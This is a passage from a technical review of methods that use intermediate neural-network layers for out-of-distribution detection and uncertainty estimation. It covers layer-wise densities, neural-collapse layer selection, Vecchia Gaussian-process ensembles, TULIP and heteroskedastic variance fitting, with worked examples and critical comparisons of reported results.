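The MNIST row is consistent with feature collapse. FashionMNIST consists of pictures of clothing, which differ from handwritten digits in almost every pixel statistic, and the first layer keeps these statistics. Deeper layers keep only what separates one digit from another, so they map pictures of shirts close to digits.

In the CIFAR-10 row, the first layer has an AUROC of 0.042. The score separates the two datasets almost perfectly but in the wrong direction, because house numbers nearly always get a higher density than the photographs the network was trained on.

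This can happen even in a simple model. Suppose a layer has 100 independent units, each with mean 0 and standard deviation 1 over the training images. The squared distance of a familiar image from the mean is then about 100, give or take 14. If the OOD images have the same mean but a standard deviation of 0.5 in each unit, their squared distance is about 25. They therefore lie closer to the mean than practically any training image, and their $-\log p(z)$ is lower by about 37, so the AUROC is close to 0.

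Training on the less varied images instead gives them a squared distance of about 100 and the more varied ones about 400, so the AUROC is close to 1. The two rows for CIFAR-10 and SVHN show this asymmetry, with an AUROC of 0.042 in one direction and 0.991 in the other. House numbers are mostly plain shapes on plain backgrounds, so their low-level features plausibly vary less than those of object photographs. Postels and colleagues don't test this explanation. They connect the failure to a known problem of generative image models, which can assign higher likelihoods to unfamiliar images than to their training data.

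The deepest layer no longer represents colour and contrast directly, so a plain image doesn't automatically look typical there. In the ResNet-18 this layer has only ten units, and the density there describes little more than the network's class scores. Its score of 0.736 is better than that of any shallower layer, but it is not a strong result. Mukhoti and colleagues measured 0.944 on the same pair with plain softmax entropy and a larger network.

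The other rows show similar differences. The first layers of a convolutional network respond to small patches, and a rotated photograph contains much the same edges and colours as an upright one, so only the deep layer detects the rotation. White noise has unusual patches, so the shallow layers detect it perfectly and the deepest does worst. Detection can therefore improve or worsen with depth, depending on whether the new images differ from the training data in local statistics or in content, and on whether they vary more or less than the training data.

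A score that also flags unusually high densities could detect the house numbers at layer 1. Reversing the existing score would also detect them, with an AUROC of 0.958, but would miss white noise. Choosing between the original and reversed scores requires examples of the OOD data.

Postels and colleagues also argue against choosing the layer by OOD detection alone, because an estimate of epistemic uncertainty should follow the network's own errors and OOD detection is not specific to any network. They rotated MNIST digits in steps of 20° and added increasing noise to SVHN images. Densities from shallow layers flagged the altered images while the change was still small, whereas the uncertainty from deep layers rose more slowly, much like that of an ensemble. If the aim is to predict where the network will fail, the deeper layers may be preferable even though they miss some unfamiliar inputs.

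### Choosing the layer by measuring collapse

In *Probabilistic Skip Connections*, Jimenez and Katzfuss choose the layer with the measures of neural collapse. They look for the deepest information about the classes that is still available before the classes shrink to points. The method has five steps:

1. At every layer, compute NC1, the share of the variance that lies within classes, and NC4, the accuracy of assigning each validation example to the nearest class mean.
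2. Among the layers with NC1 above 0.2, take the one with the highest NC4. If its NC1 is very close to 0.2, take the layers on both sides of the cutoff and join their outputs.
3. Compress the layer's output with a Tucker decomposition, explained below.
4. Fit one Gaussian per class to the compressed vectors, each with its own covariance matrix, and use the density to detect OOD inputs.
5. Fit a linear classifier to the same vectors, with a Laplace approximation for its weights, and use it for the predictions.

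The compression is necessary because a convolutional layer's full covariance matrix can be very large. For the chosen layer of a ResNet-50 on CIFAR-10, it would have 131,072 rows and columns, or about 17 billion entries. A convolutional layer outputs a grid of positions for each of many channels. Jimenez and Katzfuss compute the covariance between positions separately for each channel and ignore the covariance between channels. The Tucker decomposition, a version of principal component analysis for arrays with more than two dimensions, then finds a few directions for the channels and a few for the positions. Channels and positions can be reduced by different amounts, and they advise using the smallest sizes that leave NC1 and NC4 almost unchanged.

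The new classifier replaces all the layers above the chosen one, which shortens the network. The network loses little accuracy if the later layers mostly compress their input, as they did in the experiment by Rangamani and colleagues with fixed upper layers. In a ResNet-50 trained on CIFAR-10 without spectral normalization, Jimenez and Katzfuss found several middle layers with NC1 above 0.2 and nearly the same NC4 as the last layer. With spectral normalization, NC1 did not fall below 0.2 until the final layer, which helps explain why DDU can use the last layer.

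They tested OOD detection on networks trained on a mixture of clear and ambiguous digits, with FashionMNIST as the OOD data. On VGG-16, where DDU doesn't work, the last-layer density had an AUROC of 0.93 and the density at the chosen layer reached 1.0. On ResNet-18, all versions had an AUROC of 0.99. The new top was slightly worse than the original network at separating clear from ambiguous digits by entropy, with 0.95 instead of 0.98 for VGG-16 and 0.93 instead of 0.97 for ResNet-18.

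The calibration test used a Wide ResNet on CIFAR-10, averaged over ten trainings.

| Network | Retraining | Accuracy | NLL | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | No | 96.0% | 0.150 | 0.023 |
| With spectral normalization | Yes | 96.0% | 0.153 | 0.022 |
| With a new top at the chosen layer | No | 95.8% | 0.136 | 0.005 |

The ECE falls by more than three quarters, while accuracy drops by 0.2 points. But the comparison omits the simplest alternative, temperature scaling, which divides all the class scores by one number chosen on validation data. Mukhoti and colleagues applied it to the same architecture and dataset and got an ECE of 0.0085 with no loss of accuracy. The two studies trained their networks separately, so the figures are only roughly comparable, but most of the improvement seems to be possible without using the hidden layers.

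The cutoff of 0.2 is also hard to defend as a universal constant. Rangamani and colleagues used it to say when a layer counts as collapsed, and nobody derived it from what a density model requires. NC1 depends on the data too. With noisy labels or varied classes, it may stay above 0.2 at every layer, and then the rule just picks the most accurate one. The chosen layers had NC1 values from 0.26 for VGG-16 to 0.73 for the Wide ResNet, so the same rule produced representations with very different amounts of variation within classes. Compression raised NC1 in the ResNet-50 from 0.28 to 0.50, so the density model uses features that are less collapsed than the ones that passed the test.

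The evidence comes from MNIST-like images and CIFAR-10, both with ten classes. FashionMNIST is also a favourable choice of OOD data, because Postels and colleagues found that in a network trained on digits, every layer before the last detects it better than the last layer does. Jimenez and Katzfuss report no AUROC for CIFAR-10 against SVHN, the pair on which an earlier layer can be much worse. NC1 and NC4 are computed from the training distribution alone, so they can't be used to predict that kind of failure.

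### No layer is best everywhere

Larger comparisons confirm that the best depth varies. Following Lee and colleagues, Krumpl and colleagues fitted layer weights to different sets of OOD images. The weights favoured the shallow layers for slides of tumour tissue, the intermediate layers for video frames from surgery and the deep layers for ImageNet. Even within ImageNet, two OOD sets that both resemble the training data led to different weights. According to Guglielmo and Masana (2025), in *Leveraging Intermediate Representations for Better Out-of-Distribution Detection*, the value of intermediate layers also depends on whether the new inputs belong to new classes or to familiar classes with a changed appearance. For deeper architectures, *TrustMix* (2026) reports a better OOD signal from Mahalanobis distances at several blocks than from the last layer alone.

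Krumpl and colleagues propose an alternative, PRISM, which joins the layers before fitting any density. It averages each layer's output over the image, scales each vector to length 1 so that no layer dominates, and concatenates the vectors. It then applies principal component analysis to the training data and keeps the 512 directions with the most variance. The score is the Mahalanobis distance to the nearest class within those directions, multiplied by the squared length of the part of the vector that lies outside them. The second factor detects inputs that activate combinations of units that hardly vary in the training data. PRISM uses no OOD data at any stage.

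The table compares it with three other Mahalanobis scores. Mahalanobis++ computes the distance on last-layer vectors scaled to length 1. *MahaVar* (2026) explains that this scaling makes the features fit the Gaussian assumption better. All values are AUROCs.

| Score | ImageNet | Medical images | Industrial images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Last hidden layer | 0.898 | 0.835 | 0.953 |
| Mahalanobis++ | 0.899 | 0.841 | 0.961 |
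| Weighted layers, tuned on OOD data | 0.544 | 0.984 | 0.938 |
| PRISM | 0.900 | 0.949 | 0.966 |

The weighted combination is the best on medical images but little better than guessing on ImageNet. Joining the layers first does somewhat worse on medical images but never does badly, and on ImageNet it is almost no better than the last layer alone. The earlier layers therefore help mainly on medical images, where a different scanner or instrument changes the texture of a picture more than its subject. On these images, the part of the score outside the main directions did better alone (0.957) than the distance within them (0.914). On ImageNet it did worse (0.764 against 0.899). *MM++* (2026) is similar but joins the last hidden layer with only a few selected earlier layers.

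### Selecting layers by entropy in large pretrained models

Large vision models often come without the labelled data that class-wise Gaussians need. *Mysteries of the Deep* (Meza De la Jara, Rodriguez-Opazo and colleagues, 2025) therefore uses a confidence score instead of a density to find useful layers. It mainly studies CLIP, a model trained to place images and their captions close together in one vector space. To use CLIP as a classifier, one writes a caption such as "a photo of a dog" for each class and compares the image vector with each caption vector. A softmax over the similarities gives class probabilities, and the largest is the score. A low score marks the image as OOD.

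One study scores an intermediate layer of CLIP by passing its output through CLIP's own final projection, which was trained only for the last layer. Across the seven types of model examined, a single intermediate layer rarely beat the last one, but averaging the scores of several layers helped. If two layers separate familiar from unfamiliar images equally well but make independent errors, averaging their scores keeps the separation and halves the variance of the errors.

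Their method chooses which layers to average in three steps:

1. List every combination of up to five layers that includes the last one. A 12-layer encoder has 562 such combinations.
2. For each combination, compute the average score of a set of unlabelled familiar images, sort these scores into the bins of a histogram with shares $p_b$, and compute the entropy $-\sum_b p_b \log p_b$.
3. Keep the combination with the lowest entropy, meaning the one that gives familiar images the most similar scores.

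The selection took about 50 seconds on one graphics card, and running the chosen layers adds little time per image. The average FPR95 of the smaller-patch CLIP model (ViT-B/16) fell from 42.3% to 30.7%, and its AUROC rose from 0.908 to 0.935, with ImageNet as the familiar data and four out-of-distribution sets. On two harder sets, whose images closely resemble ImageNet's, the average AUROC rose from 0.681 to 0.757.

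The gains were uneven. For ViT-B/16, the FPR95 fell from 57.3% to 25.5% on texture images but rose from 37.4% to 45.6% on SUN scene images. The larger CLIP model, ViT-L/14, hardly changed (37.2% to 37.1%). On the Pascal-VOC photographs, an existing method that uses CLIP's local image features remained slightly better, with an FPR95 of 26.7% against 27.0% and an AUROC of 0.946 against 0.935. Models whose layers give more redundant or less consistent predictions, such as supervised vision transformers, gained less from averaging.

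The selection criterion has a weakness in principle because it uses only familiar images. A combination that gave every image the same score would have zero entropy but could not detect anything. This did not happen in practice, as Meza De la Jara and colleagues found that low entropy went with a low FPR95 across the combinations they tried. But they also found that randomly selected layers did about as well on average, with much more variation between draws. Most of the gain therefore seems to come from averaging, while the entropy rule mainly avoids unlucky choices.

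They conclude that the layers must be selected separately for each dataset. Only four layer combinations were among both the 50 best for ImageNet and the 50 best for Pascal-VOC. Those four had an average FPR95 of 30.0%, compared with 28.8% for layers chosen separately for each dataset by entropy, so a fixed set of layers would have performed almost as well. But finding the four required the OOD results for both datasets, which someone setting up a detector does not have.

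## Gaussian processes on several layers at once

No rule for picking a layer has worked on every dataset. The deep Vecchia ensemble of Jimenez and Katzfuss avoids the choice by putting a Gaussian process (GP) on every hidden layer of a trained regression network and combining the predictions. Their probabilistic skip connections use only one layer of a classifier, or two neighbouring ones. A GP on every layer is practical only if each GP needs little computation, which the Vecchia approximation makes possible.

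### The Vecchia approximation

The chain rule of probability writes the joint density of $n$ training targets as a product in which each target depends on all those before it:

$$p(y) = \prod_{i=1}^{n} p(y_i \mid y_1, \dots, y_{i-1}).$$

The later factors condition on nearly the whole dataset, which is why exact computation is slow. As *Sparse nearest neighbor Cholesky matrices in spatial statistics* (2021) recounts, Vecchia proposed in 1988 to keep only nearby points in each factor, because distant ones add little:

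$$p(y) \approx \prod_{i=1}^{n} p(y_i \mid y_{g(i)}), \qquad g(i) \subset \{1, \dots, i-1\}, \quad \lvert g(i)\rvert \le m .$$

The conditioning set $g(i)$ usually holds the $m$ nearest neighbours of point $i$ among the earlier points. Each factor is a GP prediction of one target from at most $m$ others, so the standard formulas for the posterior mean and variance apply, with the noise variance added to the posterior variance.

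The approximation treats all targets as independent if every conditioning set is empty, and it is exact if every set contains all earlier points. *Correlation-based sparse inverse Cholesky factorization for fast Gaussian-process inference* (2021) states that adding points to the sets never increases the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far the approximate distribution is from the true one.

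Small sets often suffice because of the screening effect, which means that once the near points are known, the far ones add almost nothing. *Scalable Model-Based Gaussian Process Clustering* (2023) attributes the method's accuracy to this effect. As an example, suppose the kernel is $\exp(-\lvert x - x'\rvert)$, the noise variance is 0.1, the training points are at 0 and 1, and the test point is at 2. The training point at 0 alone lowers the latent variance at the test point from 1 to 0.983. The point at 1 alone lowers it to 0.8770, and adding the point at 0 then lowers it only to 0.8768.

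The result depends on the order of the points, since a point can only have earlier points as neighbours. *Vecchia approximated Bayesian heteroskedastic Gaussian processes* (2025) orders the points at random, following recent practice. Test points come after all the training points, so any training point can be a neighbour of a test point.

*GraphGP* (2026) gives a computing time of order $nm^3$ for $n$ training points and $m$ neighbours. With 40,000 training points and 200 neighbours, this is 200 times smaller than the $n^3$ of the exact method. The log of the approximate density is a sum of $n$ terms, so one can estimate its gradient from a small random batch of points, as in ordinary network training.

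### One Gaussian process per layer

The deep Vecchia ensemble takes a trained network and its training data, and has five steps:

1. Build the datasets $D_1, \dots, D_L$, one for each hidden layer, all in the same random order.
2. In each layer's space, find the $m$ nearest earlier neighbours of every training point by Euclidean distance.
3. Fit a separate Vecchia GP to each dataset by maximising its approximate marginal likelihood.
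4. Run a test input through the network once, find its $m$ nearest training points in each layer's space, and compute a mean $\mu_k$ and a variance $\sigma_k^2$ from each layer's GP.
5. Combine the $L$ predictions into one.

Each GP uses a Matérn kernel with its own length-scale $\ell_j$ for every unit $j$ of the layer:

$$\kappa = \sigma_f^2 \left(1 + \sqrt{5}\, r + \tfrac{5}{3} r^2\right) e^{-\sqrt{5}\, r}, \qquad r^2 = \sum_j \frac{(e_{k,j}(x) - e_{k,j}(x'))^2}{\ell_j^2}.$$

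Jimenez and Katzfuss chose the Matérn kernel over the RBF kernel because it has a theoretically guaranteed screening effect as the data become dense. The RBF kernel has no such guarantee, but in practice it also works well with the Vecchia approximation.

An input can have different neighbours in different layers. Jimenez and Katzfuss treat each layer's neighbour sets as a hypothesis about which data points matter for which others. They compare this to a time series in which each value may depend on the previous one or the previous two. They keep all the hypotheses because the best one isn't known in advance.

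Their Proposition 1 gives this a formal basis by showing that one-to-one layers define proper distances on the original inputs. The ensemble is then a set of GPs on the same inputs, each using a different distance. The layers need not be continuous. A target that jumps between neighbouring inputs may vary smoothly under the distance defined by a discontinuous layer.

Real networks satisfy the condition only in part. In the bike network, the wide first layer can be one-to-one because its activation function is strictly increasing, but the narrow last layer cannot. Jimenez and Katzfuss suggest that some subsequence of the layers probably remains one-to-one. Those layers always come first, because a later layer cannot separate inputs that an earlier one has merged.

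### Combining the layers with a product of experts

A product of experts multiplies the predictive densities of several models. The generalized version raises each density to a power $\beta_k$, which acts as a weight, and the weights add up to one:

$$p(y_*) \propto \prod_{k=1}^{L} p_k(y_*)^{\beta_k}.$$

If every $p_k$ is Gaussian, so is the product, with variance and mean

$$\sigma^2 = \left(\sum_{k} \beta_k \sigma_k^{-2}\right)^{-1}, \qquad \mu = \sigma^2 \sum_{k} \beta_k \sigma_k^{-2} \mu_k .$$

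Suppose two layers each have a weight of 0.5, with means of 1.0 and 2.0 and variances of 0.04 and 1.0. The inverse variances are 25 and 1, so the combined inverse variance is $12.5 + 0.5 = 13$ and the combined variance is 0.077. The combined mean is $(12.5 \times 1.0 + 0.5 \times 2.0)/13 = 1.04$, close to the mean of the layer with the smaller variance.

The weights must add up to one for the uncertainty to be sensible far from the data. With weights of 1 each, two layers that both return a prior variance of 1 would give a combined variance of 0.5, which is lower than the prior even though there is no nearby data.

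One option is to base the weights on differential entropy. If $\sigma_{k,0}^2$ is the prior variance of layer $k$, the unnormalised weight is

$$\beta_k \propto \tfrac{1}{2}\left(\log \sigma_{k,0}^2 - \log \sigma_k^2\right),$$

which is the amount by which the training data reduced that layer's entropy at the test input. In the example, if both prior variances are 1.0, the second layer's weight is 0 and the combined prediction is simply the first layer's, with mean 1.0 and variance 0.04. Jimenez and Katzfuss are not consistent about which weights to use. They recommend the entropy weights where they describe prediction, but weights proportional to $1/\sigma_k^2$ where they compare the options.

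The method always includes each layer's noise variance in $\sigma_k^2$ before combining the layers. On the bike and kin40k data, this gave a lower NLL than combining the latent variances and adding an average noise term afterwards.

A likely reason is that a layer's latent variance can be small even when the layer has merged inputs with different targets. Suppose one layer has merged such inputs, so its noise variance has grown to 1, and a test input coincides with ten training points there. Another layer keeps the inputs apart, with a noise variance of 0.1 and one coinciding training point. With unit prior variance, both latent variances are 0.09. Adding the noise gives variances of 1.09 and 0.19, so at equal weights the second layer has nearly six times the influence of the first.

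### Agreement between layers does not enter the variance

The combined variance does not account for how well the layers agree, although Jimenez and Katzfuss write that their combination does so implicitly, with little agreement leading to more uncertainty. The variance formula contains neither the means $\mu_k$ nor any measure of how far the neighbour sets overlap. If the second layer in the example predicted 10 instead of 2, the combined mean would move to 1.35 and the variance would still be 0.077.

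A mixture averages the densities instead of multiplying them, so its variance does include the gap between the layers' means. That variance is the average of the layers' variances plus the variance of their means. In the example it is $0.52 + 0.25 = 0.77$, and with a second mean of 10 it is 20.77. The choice between a mixture and a product matters most when the layers' predictions are confident but conflict. With means of 1 and 2 and variances of 0.04 each, the product has mean 1.5 and variance 0.04, so each layer's mean is 2.5 standard deviations from the product's mean. The mixture's variance is 0.29.

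The product also weakens the defence against feature collapse. Suppose, as in the earlier example, that an unfamiliar input lies far from the training data at the first layer, which gives a variance of 1.0, but the last layer maps it onto a training example and gives 0.04. The product then has a low variance of 0.077, and entropy weights would lower it to 0.04. With $L$ equally weighted layers, the product's variance can never exceed $L$ times the smallest layer variance. If four of five layers gave a variance of 1.0 and the fifth gave 0.04, the product's variance would be 0.17.

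The growing noise term does not help here, because it grows only when the layer has merged training points with different targets. It does not grow when the layer maps an unfamiliar input onto training points whose targets agree.

Jimenez and Katzfuss show that early layers keep the information needed to recognize a point far from the data. They trained a small residual network to classify points in the plane by the sign of the first coordinate, then moved a test point far along the second coordinate, which is irrelevant to the class. Without spectral normalization, the moved point stood apart from the data at the first layer but lay among the data by the last. For this experiment, they show the representations but do not measure the combined model's variance or report an OOD detection score.

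### What the experiments found

The main test used five regression datasets from the University of California, Irvine (UCI) repository, with 16,600 to 48,800 examples each. The baselines included the network alone, a Vecchia GP on the raw inputs, and a deep GP, which stacks GPs so that the outputs of one are the inputs of the next. The table gives averages over three random splits. The network alone does not predict a variance, so its NLL column shows the best value any constant variance could give, $\log \mathrm{RMSE} + 1.42$, calculated from its root mean squared error (RMSE) on the test set.

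| Dataset | NLL, deep Vecchia ensemble | NLL, deep GP | NLL, network with constant variance | RMSE, deep Vecchia ensemble | RMSE, deep GP | RMSE, network |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| kin40k | −1.45 | −1.66 | −1.25 | 0.057 | 0.030 | 0.069 |
| Elevators | 0.35 | 0.37 | 0.34 | 0.345 | 0.346 | 0.340 |
| KEGG | −1.02 | −1.04 | −1.05 | 0.087 | 0.086 | 0.085 |
| bike | −3.48 | −2.81 | −3.70 | 0.002 | 0.004 | 0.006 |
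| protein | 0.65 | 0.94 | 0.75 | 0.494 | 0.597 | 0.514 |

In Jimenez and Katzfuss's comparison, the ensemble had the best NLL on Elevators, bike and protein, and the deep GP had the best on kin40k and KEGG, though the differences on Elevators and KEGG were within the variation between splits. The plain network made the most accurate predictions on Elevators and KEGG, and the deep GP did so on kin40k. The ensemble beat the Vecchia GP on raw inputs on every dataset, most clearly on bike, where that GP had an RMSE of 0.183. Much of the ensemble's success therefore comes from the learned features.

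The original comparison omits the constant-variance column, which is a demanding baseline. It's slightly optimistic, because in practice one would set the constant on validation data. Even so, it suggests that the ensemble's variances are no better than a single error bar on Elevators and KEGG. On bike, the ensemble's errors are small enough that a well-chosen constant would give an NLL of about −4.8, so its variances are on the wrong scale. On protein, the ensemble's NLL is better than the network's by more than its smaller errors explain, which is evidence that its variances are informative.

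A second comparison, on kin40k and bike, used networks with ReLU activations. On kin40k, the deep Vecchia ensemble had an NLL of −1.81, compared with −1.72 for an ensemble of five networks, −1.65 for Monte Carlo dropout (which averages 20 passes with random units switched off) and −1.54 for the best deep kernel. Its RMSE was slightly worse than the five-network ensemble's (0.046 against 0.042). On bike, its NLL was −4.47, compared with −3.52 for the five-network ensemble.

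This comparison also shows what combining the layers is worth. The table gives the NLL of each layer's GP alone for the ReLU networks.

| Dataset | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 | Layer 4 | All combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| kin40k | −0.86 | −1.58 | −1.72 | −1.73 | −1.81 |
| bike | −4.36 | −4.42 | −4.50 | −4.45 | −4.47 |

The combination does better than any single layer on kin40k, but slightly worse than the third layer alone on bike. Its main benefit is that the user doesn't have to find the best layer.

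Jimenez and Katzfuss also applied the method to Chemformer, a transformer for molecules pre-trained on 100 million molecules. They fine-tuned it on three small datasets of chemical properties, with ten random splits of each. The ensemble lowered the RMSE from 0.57 to 0.35 on ESOL (solubility in water), from 2.23 to 1.32 on FreeSolvation (the energy released or absorbed when a molecule dissolves) and from 0.73 to 0.61 on Lipophilicity (how readily a molecule dissolves in fat).

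These figures use 200 neighbours for the first two datasets and 400 for the third. Exact GPs had almost the same errors (RMSEs of 0.35, 1.30 and 0.60) and a slightly worse NLL on all three datasets.

The improvements are large, but the reported results include no GP on the last layer alone, so they don't show how much the other layers contribute. The FreeSolvation baseline is also weak, since the fine-tuned network did worse on every split than its developers reported.

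An artificial example shows how earlier layers can improve a prediction. The S-curve dataset contains 1,000 points along a curved shape in three dimensions. A network with three hidden layers of two units each kept two groups of points apart in the first layer but mixed them in the last. Its mean squared error was 0.065, compared with 0.018 for the ensemble on all three layers. With hidden layers of 10, 5, 2 and 2 units, the ensemble reduced the error from 0.18 to 0.000042. Such narrow networks discard much more information than ordinary ones, so gains this large are unlikely elsewhere.

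The neighbours can also help to explain a prediction, because they are actual training examples. Jimenez and Katzfuss inspected the neighbours of two images in two hidden layers of a network trained on MNIST digits, which illustrates the idea but is too small a sample to test it. The network classified one image, an 8, correctly, and its neighbours were all eights in both layers. The network misread the other image, a 9, as a 5, and its neighbours were all nines in the earlier layer and a mixture of nines and fives in the later one. The 9 was also twice as far from its neighbours as the 8 was in one layer, and five times as far in the other. The greater distance would raise a GP's variance, while the mixed labels would change only its mean.

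### What the method requires

The main practical drawback is that the training data must remain available at prediction time. The UCI network has 752 hidden units in total, so storing its representations for 40,000 examples takes about 120 megabytes at four bytes per number. For 100 million examples it would take 300 gigabytes. Every prediction also requires one neighbour search per layer. Jimenez and Katzfuss reduce the search time by dividing the stored points into clusters and searching only the closest ones.

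The other main restriction is the Gaussian likelihood. The product of the layers' predictions has a simple formula only because each prediction is Gaussian, so the method does not apply directly to classification. Jimenez and Katzfuss suggest combining the latent functions instead, but this would need a better way to merge the layers' noise terms. They also suggest replacing the neighbour-based GPs with inducing points, which would reduce storage, but predictions could no longer be explained by their neighbouring training examples.

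### Layered intermediate predictions for classifiers

Benkert and colleagues also use several layers, but they work with classifiers and average uncertainty scores instead of multiplying densities. Their method, TULIP (Transitional Uncertainty with Layered Intermediate Predictions), attaches small classifiers to a residual network at regular intervals. Each has a linear layer followed by the same kind of GP output layer that SNGP uses. The small classifiers and the network train together, with equal weight on every loss. The network's own output gives the predicted class.

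For $K$ classes, each small classifier turns its class scores $g_1, \dots, g_K$ into an uncertainty

$$u = \frac{K}{K + \sum_{c} \exp(g_c)} .$$

With ten classes and all scores at 0, $u$ is 0.5. If one score rises to 10, $u$ falls to 0.0005. The final uncertainty is a weighted average of these values. If the weights are positive, a layer with high uncertainty for an input always raises the average, and a layer with low uncertainty cannot cancel it as it can in a product.

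To set the weights without any OOD data, Benkert and colleagues hold out 10% of the training images and discard their labels. For each held-out image, they count how often the predicted class changes from one small classifier to the next, and they mark images with many changes as uncertain. They then fit a logistic regression to predict this mark from the separate uncertainties and use its coefficients as the weights. Training images would be a poor choice because the classifiers have all learned the same labels for them and should rarely disagree. Even on the held-out images, changes were so rare in the smaller datasets that a single change had to be enough to mark an image as uncertain.

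The table shows results for a ResNet-50, with SVHN house numbers as the OOD data.

| Method | CIFAR-10 accuracy | CIFAR-10 AUROC | CIFAR-100 accuracy | CIFAR-100 AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard network | 95.5% | 0.927 | 77.6% | 0.859 |
| SNGP | 95.0% | 0.976 | 75.1% | 0.900 |
| Ensemble of five networks | 96.3% | 0.943 | 79.5% | 0.857 |
| TULIP | 94.9% | 0.946 | 78.4% | 0.955 |

SNGP is clearly better on CIFAR-10 and TULIP on CIFAR-100. TULIP also degrades less in deep networks. With a 152-layer ResNet on CIFAR-10, SNGP's AUROC fell to 0.847 and its accuracy to 90.5%, while TULIP had 0.945 and 94.2%. Benkert and colleagues attribute this to the weaker guarantee that spectral normalization gives in deep networks. TULIP takes no longer to run than a standard network but needs about 1.5 times the memory.

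Both the weights and the GP layers contribute to TULIP's AUROC. On CIFAR-10 against SVHN, it fell from 0.946 to 0.840 with equal weights and to 0.811 when ordinary output layers replaced the GPs. The calibration results are hard to interpret because the reported ECE of the standard network on CIFAR-100 is 1.11, although an ECE as usually defined cannot exceed 1.

In these experiments TULIP changes how the network is trained, so it isn't post-hoc. Benkert and colleagues tested a post-hoc version by training the small classifiers on a ResNet-101 already trained on ImageNet. Its AUROC for telling clean images from corrupted ones was 0.885, compared with 0.867 for the network's own confidence and 0.877 for Monte Carlo dropout. With a vision transformer it was 0.851, compared with 0.822 and 0.839. The gains are consistent but much smaller than those on CIFAR-100.

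### Fitting the noise variance on held-out data

The GPs in the deep Vecchia ensemble each assume one noise variance for all inputs. In many problems the noise depends on the input. Jordahn, Harrison and colleagues (2026), in *Deep Heteroskedastic Regression*, estimate such a variance from the layers of a finished network. For each layer $l$ they fit a linear model

$$\sigma_l^2(x) = \log\bigl(1 + \exp(w_l^\top e_l(x))\bigr),$$

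where the outer function keeps the variance positive. The network still supplies the predicted mean $\mu(x)$, and the weights $w_l$ minimise the NLL. The final prediction is an equal mixture of one Gaussian per layer, all with the same mean, so its variance is the average of the layers' variances. The method doesn't use a GP and stores no training data, and a prediction needs only a few extra multiplications.

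The fitting must use data the network was not trained on. A large network can fit its training targets almost perfectly, including their noise, and the variance that minimises the NLL of a single example is its squared error. Suppose the error is 0.001 on a training example but about 0.1 on new ones. Fitting on the training data gives a variance of 0.000001, and the NLL of a new example is then about 5,000. With a variance of 0.01, it would be −0.88.

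Jordahn and colleagues observed this in networks that learn the mean and variance together. One such network, which estimated age from face photographs, had a test NLL of 27.4. Multiplying all its variances by one constant, chosen on held-out data, reduced the NLL to 3.37. The method fitted across the layers gave an NLL of 3.25.

The same mechanism could affect the deep Vecchia ensemble, which fits its noise variances to the network's own training data. If the network has memorised noise, its deep representations line up with the noisy targets. The GPs on those layers then estimate too little noise and get more weight in the product. The UCI results show no drastic failure of this kind, perhaps because Jimenez and Katzfuss chose the networks' dropout and weight decay by validation error.

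Using several layers matters for the variance because the last layer is used only to predict the mean. If the target's mean depends on one input variable and its noise on another, a network trained to predict the mean doesn't need to keep the second variable. In the experiments, linear models on intermediate layers generally had a better negative log-likelihood than those on the last layer.

However, a small nonlinear network on the last layer closed the gap on 10 of 13 prediction tasks when its weight decay was well chosen. The last layer therefore often held the information, but in a form that a linear model could not use.

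Jordahn and colleagues tested ten properties of small molecules from the QM9 dataset, the face photographs and two tabular datasets. Among methods that learn the variance during training, all rescaled on the same held-out data, theirs had the best NLL on ten of the 13 tasks. The gains were largest on four energy targets, with an NLL of −3.46 against −2.98 for the best competitor on one of them. On one of these targets, 200 held-out examples were enough to outperform the competitors. On California house prices, the method did clearly worse, with an NLL of 0.52 against 0.43.

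The most direct comparison with a last-layer GP uses UMA and AllScAIP, two very large models that predict molecular energies. Jordahn and colleagues could not feasibly retrain either model, so they fitted every method on 10,000 held-out molecules.

| Method | NLL, UMA | NLL, AllScAIP |
|---|---|---|
| Constant variance | 0.29 | −0.35 |
| Bayesian linear regression on the last layer | 0.26 | 0.14 |
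| Last-layer Laplace | 0.27 | −0.40 |
| Variance fitted across the layers | −1.36 | −1.94 |

The last-layer methods do little better than a constant, or do worse. They assume the same noise for every molecule, and with 10,000 examples their latent variance is probably small, so their total variance is nearly constant. In these models, most of the useful information about errors seems to come from how the noise varies.

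Jordahn and colleagues argue that the deep Vecchia ensemble would be impractical for models used to simulate molecular motion. Simulating one nanosecond can take up to a million model calls, and each call would require a neighbour search at every layer. Their comparisons don't include the ensemble.

A fitted noise variance does not measure distance from the training data, however. Jordahn and colleagues used it to distinguish QM9 molecules from molecules in another dataset, Alchemy. On the four energy targets, their method had an AUROC of 0.71 to 0.72, while a network that learned mean and variance together had 0.82 to 0.93. On two other targets, the energy of the highest occupied orbital and the gap to the lowest unoccupied one, their method had 0.87 and 0.89, while the other methods had at most 0.71 and 0.76. A linear model can be expected to give such uneven results because its variance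 rises in one direction of feature space and falls in the opposite one, so an unfamiliar molecule can receive either a high or a low variance.

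## Gaussian processes in place of activation functions

Most of the GP methods so far replace the network's prediction with a new one. Jordahn and colleagues fit a variance across the layers that leaves the prediction unchanged but does not measure distance from the training data. GAPA (Gaussian Process Activations) aims to keep the prediction and provide a variance that reflects this distance. It replaces a layer's activation function $\phi$ in the frozen network with a GP and passes the GP's variance on to the output.

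### Learned activation functions

GP activation functions began as a way of training networks. *Gaussian Process Neurons Learn Stochastic Activation Functions* (2017) puts a zero-mean GP prior on the activation function and learns it together with the weights. *Activation-Level Uncertainty in Deep Neural Networks* (Morales-Álvarez, Hernández-Lobato and colleagues, 2021) keeps the weights as ordinary numbers and gives each unit its own one-dimensional GP. Training adjusts the weights, the kernel settings and a few inducing points per unit to maximise a lower bound on the marginal likelihood.

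GP activations are meant to fix a known fault of Bayesian neural networks, which are often overconfident in the gap between two clusters of training points. To test for this, researchers sort a dataset by one input variable, train on the outer two thirds and test on the middle third. On the Energy and Naval datasets, Bayesian networks had extremely high negative log-likelihoods (NLLs) in the gap, although their errors were similar to those of the other methods. GP activations avoided these high NLLs, especially with the triangular kernel $\max(1 - \lvert x - x'\rvert/\ell,\, 0)$, which gives piecewise linear functions similar to ReLU.

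This method needs its own training run, and every prediction averages over random samples. Its prior mean is zero, so the network has to learn the shape of each activation function from the data, whereas GAPA starts from the activation function the network already has.

### Why the prediction stays the same

Take one layer of a finished network, with pre-activations $z = Wh + b$ (the inputs to the nonlinearity) and outputs $\phi(z)$. Bergna and colleagues proceed as follows:

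1. Run the training inputs through the network once and store the pre-activation vectors $z_1, \dots, z_N$.
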